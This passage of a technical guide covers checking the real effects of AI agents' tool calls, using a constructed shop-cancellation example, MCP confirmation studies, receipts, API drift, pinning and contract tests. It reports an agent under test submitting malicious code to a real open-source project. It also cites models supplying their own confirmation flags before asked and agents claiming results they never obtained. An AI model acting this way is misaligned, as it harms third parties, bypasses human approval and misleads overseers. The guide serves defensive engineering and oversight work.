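Expected: status "cancelled", two units back in stock, one full refund,
          one email to the customer, one notice to the warehouse

1. Does order 1042 match the description above?
2. What is missing from the expected effects, or wrong?
3. Does a second identical request refund or email again?
4. Does any later job or other subscriber act on a cancellation?
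5. Which effects can you reverse, and until when?

Evidence: please send the change log for one recent cancellation on this
account, or the code that handles it, and say which of your answers
come from checking and which from memory. "Don't know" is fine.
```

The message asks about one request on one account, and the maintainer can correct a list instead of writing one. Its last sentence is important because people tend to guess when asked a direct question. Two possible replies show what the operator could gain.

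| Point | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "The latest" | "Release 412. I checked this account today" |
| Effects | "It cancels the order and refunds the customer" | "Your list is right. Tuesday's log is attached" |
| Repeats | "Safe to retry" | "A repeat doesn't refund again, but it does send a second email" |
| Later jobs | No reply | "At 02:00 a job deletes the delivery details of cancelled orders" |
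| Reversal | "Contact support" | "We can reinstate the order until that job runs. We can't recall the refund" |
| Limits | No reply | "I don't know what the warehouse does with the notice" |

Every line of the vague answer may be true, but "safe to retry" could mean only that the customer won't get the money twice. The useful answer lets the operator stop the agent from repeating cancellations and have a person review them before 02:00. The operator can also use the attached log to check part of the answer without trusting its author.

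### The cost of asking

A careful reply like that could take an engineer several hours, and agents can generate enquiries much faster than people can answer them. Open-source projects already have this problem with security reports. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, while some now receive hundreds at once. He also mentions two to eight hours of unbudgeted time for a maintainer. If each report takes that long, a hundred would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty working weeks.

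Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, shut down its bug bounty after estimating that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. A question about a refund is easier to handle than a security report, but maintainers who get too many such questions could easily start ignoring them all.

A rough calculation helps to decide when an enquiry is worth sending. Let $n$ be the number of calls that the answer will cover, $p$ the chance that a call does harm the operator doesn't know about, $q$ the chance that the answer would reveal it, $L$ the loss from one harmful call, and $C$ the cost of asking and answering. The enquiry is worthwhile if

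$$n\,p\,q\,L > C$$

Suppose that $p$ is 1%, $q$ is 80%, and three hours of work cost €300.

| Planned action | $n$ | $L$ | Expected loss prevented | Worth €300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one order | 1 | €40 | €0.32 | No |
| Cancel a year's orders | 10,000 | €40 | €3,200 | Yes |
| Delete one database volume | 1 | €100,000 | €800 | Yes |

The middle row overstates the case for asking, because the shop would probably notice after a few double refunds and stop the agent long before a year had passed. With the volume, there is no chance to step in after the first mistake, so a single irreversible action can justify an enquiry when thousands of small, correctable ones may not. If the operator can make a separate backup first, $L$ falls and asking may no longer be worthwhile.

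The calculation also doesn't account for the maintainer bearing most of $C$ while the operator bears most of $L$, so operators who count only their own time will ask too often. A paid support contract corrects for this, but volunteer maintainers don't have one. An operator should at least require a person's approval for each enquiry, send it once for all its agents, and publish the answer where others can find it.

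### Maintainers who never agreed to check

People sometimes check an agent's work without being asked. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a security exercise with open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The project's maintainer, who had no part in the test, reviewed the code and refused it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, had examined the code and warned the maintainer. Demir did not realise he was dealing with an AI agent.

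An open-source maintainer who invites contributions from strangers has not agreed to serve as the last safeguard in someone else's experiment. Reviewing contributions is part of the job, so the maintainer has arguably agreed to review honest ones, but only if the project accepts work from agents. Some projects don't, and Axios reports that Matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts, turned one agent away for this reason.

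Operators can't count on a remote system's maintainers to catch an agent's mistakes. The maintainers may be on holiday or in a hurry, and the operator doesn't know who they are. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Operators should therefore plan for mistakes to go unnoticed. They can block an agent from writing to systems whose maintainers haven't agreed to it, and if something gets through anyway, they should promptly tell the people affected what the agent did. AISI contacted the people affected after the event and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

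### Previews and confirmation by the server

Maintainers can avoid many questions by building the answers into the service. For example, the server can return a preview of a call's effects and wait for a second request before acting. A dry run can produce this preview if it also predicts effects such as refunds and emails.

If a person approves a preview of an action, the approval should apply only to that exact action and be usable only once. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests agent software for both properties. In one framework it audited, the action could change after the user had approved it, even in versions outside the published affected range.

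A server can also wait for a human's answer before acting. MCP supports this through elicitation: the server sends a question, and the host (the application that runs the model) shows it to the user. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured how often servers do this. They took 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry (the 200 with the most stars and 800 drawn at random) and read the code without running it. Their definition of a destructive tool is close to the one given earlier, but also covers tools that can run arbitrary commands.

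| Tier | What stands in the way of a destructive call by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing on the server, though a label warns the host | 20% |
| T2 | A confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% |
| T3 | A question to the user, but the call goes ahead if the host can't show it | 0.2% |
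| T4 | A refusal unless a human has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% interval, 82% to 95%) therefore have no confirmation on the server. A confirmation adds little if the model can supply it. In tests where the user had asked for a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it. In the sample, 168 tools use elicitation to ask the user by default, but 130 of them can still run without a human answer when the host can't relay the question.

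Many developers apparently expect the software on the other side of the connection to ask for approval. According to its documentation, one server skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yet 32 of the 41 popular open-source hosts and developer toolkits in the study have no approval step by default. When Yao and colleagues paired the sampled destructive tools with the 25 hosts that are finished applications, 60.7% of the pairs allowed the call without enforced human approval.

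Changing the hosts would help most. If every host prompted unless a tool's label marked it as read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%. But users would also see a prompt for 82.6% of the harmless tools in the comparison, up from 32.5%. If every server refused when it couldn't ask for approval, no call would run without approval, but 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal.

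#### Errors in finding the tools

The 90% figure depends on correcting a large error. A rule-based program, the extractor, identified destructive tools by searching the code for warning labels, confirmation code and verbs such as "delete". To check it, two language models listed every tool in 40 of the repositories. The extractor had flagged 54 of the 319 destructive tools in these repositories, leaving 83% unflagged. It had not found 131 of the unflagged tools, and had found the other 134 without recognising them as destructive.

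The extractor used confirmation code as one of its cues, so it was more likely to miss tools that had none. Among the tools it flagged, 28% required a confirmation that the model could supply, but the figure dropped to 8.9% once Yao and colleagues added the tools it had missed. The corrected total seems fairly stable, since leaving out any one of the 40 repositories keeps it between 87% and 91%. The split between unlabelled and labelled tools is much less certain, and the 70% could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

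The extractor also flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, including 97 of the 366 that the language models examined closely. Two people who checked 60 of the models' labels thought that five more actions labeled destructive were reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

### Delayed deletion and receipts

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake that no confirmation caught. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour hold to deletions made through its API. Atlassian (2022) announced a longer delay in a November update on its own incident. The company would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, alert the site's administrators and restore it on request. Suspension has an advantage over a silent hold because users lose access at once and will complain while the site can still be restored.

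The same idea works for some actions that aren't deletions. The shop could mark order 1042 as cancelled immediately but wait ten minutes before it requests the refund, emails the customer and notifies the warehouse. However, the warehouse might ship the parcel during those ten minutes.

After the call, a receipt can list what changed. The shop's might look like this:

```
{"request": "req-88",
 "changed": ["orders/1042.status: paid -> cancelled",
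             "products/77.available: +2"],
 "sent": ["refund request", "customer email", "warehouse notice"],
 "can_reinstate_until": "02:00"}
```

This answers most of the model enquiry for every cancellation without taking up an engineer's time. The shop's developers should generate the list from the changes and messages that their software records, because a fixed list would still include a refund for merchants who have switched refunds off.

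*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a stricter kind of receipt. The called service signs it with its own key, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log, so neither the agent nor the company running it can forge one. The required fields include the type of action, a status, a time, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the input and output. Such a receipt would prove how the shop answered a particular cancellation request, but it would include the refund only if the shop added that in an optional field. The service could also sign something false, and the log could leave out some receipts without the owner noticing.

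Creating one of these receipts takes about half a millisecond of computing time, but Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero because services have no reason to issue them. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, or that payment systems could settle only with services that provide them.

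## How long a verified effect stays true

A test result, a maintainer's answer or a receipt describes a service as it was on one day. Drift is a change in an interface, its description or its behaviour after someone has built or tested an agent against it. Drift can make a correct finding false without anyone telling the agent's operator.

### Four kinds of drift

The constructed shop's cancellation call could drift in four ways:

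- **Schema.** The shop starts to require a `reason` field and refuses requests without one.
- **Description.** A technical writer adds a sentence about the customer email, and the software stays as it was.
- **Behaviour behind an unchanged description.** The shop now refunds customers in store credit instead of to the card. The request, the reply and the description are the same as before, so a description that was once accurate is now misleading.
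- **Account settings or connected services.** The merchant switches off automatic refunds, so the same software cancels orders without refunding anyone.

| Change | Trial in a test account | Check after a live call | Audit trail | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reason` required | Notices, since the old request fails | Notices | Shows refused requests | Know |
| New sentence in the description | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | May know |
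| Store credit | Notices only if the tester watches the payment company's sandbox | Misses it if the check only adds up refund amounts | Shows no request to the payment company | Know |
| Automatic refunds off | Misses it, since the test account has its own settings | Notices the missing refund | Shows no refund request | Know if they look up this account |

An operator can find the new sentence only by comparing the old description with the new one. Some changes don't show up in any of the four kinds of evidence. If the warehouse started charging the merchant €5 for each cancelled shipment, nothing in the shop's systems would show it, and the merchant would find out from an invoice.

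A schema update can also keep every old call valid while letting the tool accept new ones. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines such updates to MCP servers. One mobile-automation server added two arguments for local file paths to 37 of its tools, so an agent could make calls that its operator had never tested. The study shows that such updates exist but doesn't estimate how common they are.

### The August 2026 registry census

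Kraishan produced the largest count of changes by comparing successive versions of the servers in the official MCP registry. Of the 21,643 servers listed in August 2026, 8,900 had published more than one version. The comparison covered each server's description, the packages users install and the addresses of remote servers.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change in what the server advertised | 51.1% |
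| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| A rewritten description | 36.4% |
| A remote address moved to a different host under the same registry name | 4.2% |

A change is "silent" if the text or the destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Every rewritten description counts, even a corrected typo, so the 40.6% includes many edits that probably had no consequences.

The 370 servers that moved host are more worrying, because a client that has already installed one isn't notified of the move. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves was malicious and thinks most were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine migration from a takeover.

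The census can't measure changes in what tools do, because none of the registry's 72,606 version records lists a server's tools. A developer could rewrite a `cancel_order` tool to also close the customer's account without changing any of the fields compared. The 51.1% therefore doesn't estimate how often effects change. It includes harmless rewording and leaves out the changes that matter most to someone who has verified an effect.

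*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) classifies changes in the version histories of 515 MCP servers, such as added, removed and replaced tools, new parameters and reworded descriptions. These are mostly interface changes, so they don't show how often a tool's effects changed.

### The same call with a different effect

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found real releases that handle the same call differently. If the caller supplies only a name, the `create_repository` tool in GitHub's MCP server requests a public repository in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0. Both versions accept the call. An agent that omits the privacy setting because it has read the newer description could publish private code if the server is running the older version.

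The descriptions of those two versions differ, so comparing them would reveal the change, but the same check would miss changes in some other tools. For example, DBHub, an MCP server for databases, has a read-only mode. In version 0.22.2, a certain call changed the database even in that mode, while version 0.22.6 refuses the same call. The tool's description does not show this difference.

The server can also change after a model writes a call but before the call runs, for instance while a person is deciding whether to approve it. Kim and Kang tested this with an invented tool and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model left out the recipient because the default recipient was safe. While each call waited for approval, the server changed the default recipient and announced that its tool list had changed. All 12 waiting calls still ran with their old arguments and reached the new recipient.

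Writing out every argument guards against changed defaults. When the call included `private: true`, both versions of GitHub's server requested a private repository. However, explicit arguments wouldn't have kept the shop's refunds going to the card.

### When only the interface changes

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested the opposite case, in which only a tool's presentation changes, not its behavior. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 300 dialogues that each required one tool call, then repeated the test with altered interfaces.

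| What changed | Accuracy before → after | Net loss out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples or marketing language in the description | 76.0% → 74.7% | 4 |
| Renamed or reordered parameters | 76.7% → 76.0% | 2 |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 75.7% → 71.0% | 14 |
| All three | 76.3% → 71.3% | 15 |

The extra tool caused nearly all the damage. If the shop added a tool for cancelling subscriptions, an agent might start choosing it to cancel ordinary orders, even though `cancel_order` had not changed. Operators should therefore retest an agent when it gains new tools, and worry less about small wording changes.

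A program that compares calls with the schema could catch most of the errors. In the main run, the model failed 22 dialogues that it had handled correctly before the changes, and in 20 of them its call was invalid or incomplete. On a second benchmark with heavier changes, all 45 such failures involved invalid or incomplete calls. When the researchers sent the error messages back to the model, it recovered 19 of the 22 and 33 of the 45.

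The researchers designed the changes themselves. As a rough check on realism, they compared them with 11 entries in the changelogs of Stripe and the note-taking service Notion. Six entries matched directly, three came close, and two were larger restructurings that the experiment does not cover. Stronger models' scores probably drop less. The score of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, fell only 2.5 percentage points on the second benchmark.

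### Why a loud failure is safer

When the shop refuses cancellation requests without a `reason`, the operator can see from the error that something has changed and start fixing the problem the same day. Each refused order stays as it was, so a parcel may still ship because nobody could cancel it.

The switch to store credit is a silent failure. If the agent cancels 30 orders a day and nobody notices for 90 days, 2,700 customers will have store credit instead of their money.

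Agents are better at noticing explicit errors than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into simulated services and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

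The models tested were fairly old, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so current models may do better. But the test was easier than detecting much real drift, because the wrong value appeared in the reply. A cancellation that now pays store credit returns the same reply as before, so an agent could detect the change only by checking elsewhere.

An agent that misses a tool fault can report a false result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently stated results they had never obtained in between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault. The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model.

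### Repairs that run but do the wrong thing

Fixing a visible failure can create a silent one. Suppose a coding agent responds to the shop's new rule by adding `reason: "other"` to every request. The errors stop, but the shop treats "other" as the merchant's fault and refunds the delivery charge too, so the merchant now loses a few euros on each cancellation.

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a check before release would let such a repair through. They built 73 tasks, most of them from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one case, a newer version of Python adds up decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals no longer match those already stored in a ledger. They listed possible repairs for each task, ran each one on the new version and compared the results with requirements that the check did not include.

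With only typical inputs, the check passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. The researchers then added one input to each task, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, and the check passed 6.5%. It blocked about 1% of correct repairs in both cases. The input mattered more than the number of assertions, as it had for the planted tool faults that Bellibatlu and colleagues' checker missed.

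These percentages depend on which wrong repairs are on the list. The first figure fell to 27.8% with a longer list, because many of the added repairs failed in obvious ways. The researchers also added wrong repairs that matched the old results on typical inputs, and on average 16.8% of those passed even with the extra input.

The extra input also helped less with a stronger model's mistakes. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a list, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna wrote 23 wrong programs that ran, so its figures are rough, but they suggest that a better model makes fewer mistakes and that those mistakes are harder to catch.

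The study doesn't cover web APIs, where the check would be harder to build. The researchers got the expected results by running the old program on the old version of the software, but the shop's customers can't run last month's release. They have to save the shop's results before the shop changes.

### Estimating when a finding expires

Suppose that a call's effects have a chance $r$ of changing without notice in any month, and that the months are independent. The chance that a finding is out of date after $n$ months is

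$$P(n) = 1 - (1-r)^n$$

With an assumed rate of 5% a month, this gives $1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$ after six months, or about one chance in four. An operator who wants to keep the chance below some limit $a$ should check again after

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-a)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

months. The last column of the table uses a limit of 10%.

| Assumed monthly rate | Out of date after 6 months | After 12 months | Months until the chance reaches 10% |
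|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 10.5 |
| 2% | 11% | 22% | 5.2 |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 74% | 93% | 0.5 |

How long a verified effect stays true depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of change, and nobody has measured that rate well. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that an earlier study tracked the registry over time but recorded descriptions and other metadata, not the behaviour of live servers.

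The nearest measurement is in *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which saved the responses of 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers, then sent the same requests again eleven times over 77 days. The responses of seven tools changed although the servers' version numbers did not. That is about 5% of the tools a month, but it is a poor estimate of how often effects change. All the tools were read-only, and three of the seven reported the weather, so their responses were expected to change. Three others changed only the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation.

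The seventh tool recommends pages of AWS documentation. Counting only this tool as changed gives a rate of about 0.7% a month and cuts the chance of an outdated finding after six months from 26% to 4%. The change was in an answer the tool returned, not in its effects on the world. The researchers picked servers from reputable publishers, and other servers may change more often.

The formula also assumes a constant rate of change, while real changes cluster around releases. An agent rarely depends on only one call. If it uses 20 calls, each with an independent 5% chance of changing in a given month, the chance that at least one changes that month is 64%. Calls to the same provider often change together, which would lower that figure.

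### What should trigger a new check

The calculation gives a latest date for a new check. Other events should bring it forward.

| Trigger | How the operator notices | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A changed file hash | Software computes a hash of the API description or tool list every day and compares it with the stored one | Any change behind an unchanged description |
| A new version number | It appears in the description, the release notes or a response header | Changes that the provider releases without a new number |
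| A deprecation notice | The response carries HTTP's `Deprecation` header, or its `Sunset` header with the date on which an address is likely to stop working | Changes to calls that the provider isn't retiring, and providers that don't send the headers |
| An odd audit entry | A cancellation has no matching refund request, for example | Effects that the trail doesn't record |
| Elapsed time | The date for a new check arrives | Anything that changes before that date |

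Reordering two fields changes the hash, so a different hash doesn't prove that anything important changed. The software can avoid many false alarms by sorting the fields before hashing. For an MCP server, the software has to hash the list of tools that the server returns, because the registry entry doesn't contain one.

If an MCP server wraps the shop's API and passes on only the order's status, neither the agent nor its operator receives a deprecation notice sent in a header.

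The triggers work only if the operator has stored what each finding depended on. A record for the cancellation call might look like this, with the date of the next check taken from the 5% row of the table:

```
{"call": "POST /orders/{id}/cancel",
 "effects": ["status cancelled", "stock returned", "card refunded",
             "customer emailed", "warehouse notified"],
 "checked": "2026-12-01",
 "shop_release": "412",
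 "description_hash": "9f2c41d0",
 "settings": {"automatic_refunds": true},
 "check_again_by": "2027-02-01"}
```

Agents that keep notes on their past calls need to record which API version each note came from. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) warns that stored examples of tool use become invalid as APIs change, and that few systems track the version an example came from. Du's proposals for unreliable memories include lowering an agent's confidence in a stored conclusion over time and deleting conclusions that nothing has confirmed within a set period.

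### Version pinning

Pinning prevents an update from replacing a tested tool unnoticed. To pin a version, an operator records the exact release of a package, ideally with its hash, and installs only that release. In the registry census, Kraishan recommends that clients also pin a remote server's host when they first connect and alert the user if it changes.

The pin must also cover the package's dependencies. In the 77-day replay, the three tools with new error messages had kept their own version numbers. But they relied on a library for which their developers had specified only a range of versions, and the reinstallation apparently brought in a different version. A lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency, would have prevented this.

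A remote service can change even when the client that calls it is pinned. For example, a pinned `cancel_order` tool would send the same request every time, but the shop could still change how it handles that request. The tool that recommends AWS documentation stayed at the same version, but the difference between its current and original responses grew from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 by day 55. Chen and colleagues attribute the early changes to the documentation service that the tool queries.

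Some providers let callers request a dated version of the API. This helps keep field names and formats stable, but it can't control what a bank or warehouse does, and providers eventually retire old versions.

Pinning a version also preserves its faults. An operator who had pinned DBHub 0.22.2 would still have a read-only mode that allows writes. Exact pinning can also block harmless calls. Kim and Kang tested six calls that were pending when the server's version changed. Under the new version, three of the calls would have kept repositories private and three would have made them public. Exact pinning blocked all six, while general approval of the new version allowed all six. Their own system compared each call with effects derived from the new version's source code and allowed only the three that kept repositories private. Outside callers can't make this comparison for a closed service because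 they can't read its source code.

### Contract tests

A contract test sends a fixed request and compares the outcome with a saved expectation. For the cancellation call, a test could rerun the original state comparison, including the refund request, and check that it finds the same differences as the last run. The test would then fail if the refund method changed, even if the API's reply stayed the same.

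In one version of the method, customers write the tests and the provider runs them before each release. This can catch a change before it reaches anyone, but a small customer can rarely persuade a large provider to run its tests.

A contract test covers only the inputs and systems its author chose. The study of code repairs suggests adding a new input for every relevant entry in the release notes, such as an order paid with two cards when the notes mention split payments. A language model can write these inputs, but it shouldn't decide which old results still apply. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the model tended to mark inputs as no longer binding when they were the ones that revealed the change. When the researchers dropped the marked inputs, the share of wrong repairs that passed rose from 7.0% to 15.7%.

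### Recurring trial calls

A recurring trial repeats a few saved calls on a schedule. As in a state comparison, the tester first notes what varies on its own, and later runs raise an alarm only if a response differs by more than that. Without this allowance for normal variation, the 77-day replay would have flagged 12 tools a day after the first recordings, and only four of those had really drifted.

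Calls that change data should be made in a test account, so checks on live calls and the audit trail have to cover changes to the live account's settings.

A small set of trials also misses many changes. When Chen and colleagues applied a fixed alarm rule to their final replay, with at most 32 calls per tool, it detected three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had only one saved call each, too few to trigger an alarm.

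Tests can also miss a change during a gradual release. Providers often update their servers a few at a time, so for a while the result of a call depends on which server handles it. If half the servers run the new version and each call reaches one at random, a single trial has a 50% chance of missing the change, and five trials have about a 3% chance of all missing it.

How often a trial is rerun limits the damage from a change that the trial can detect. At 30 cancellations a day, up to 210 refunds can be wrong before a weekly trial runs again, and up to 30 before a daily one does.
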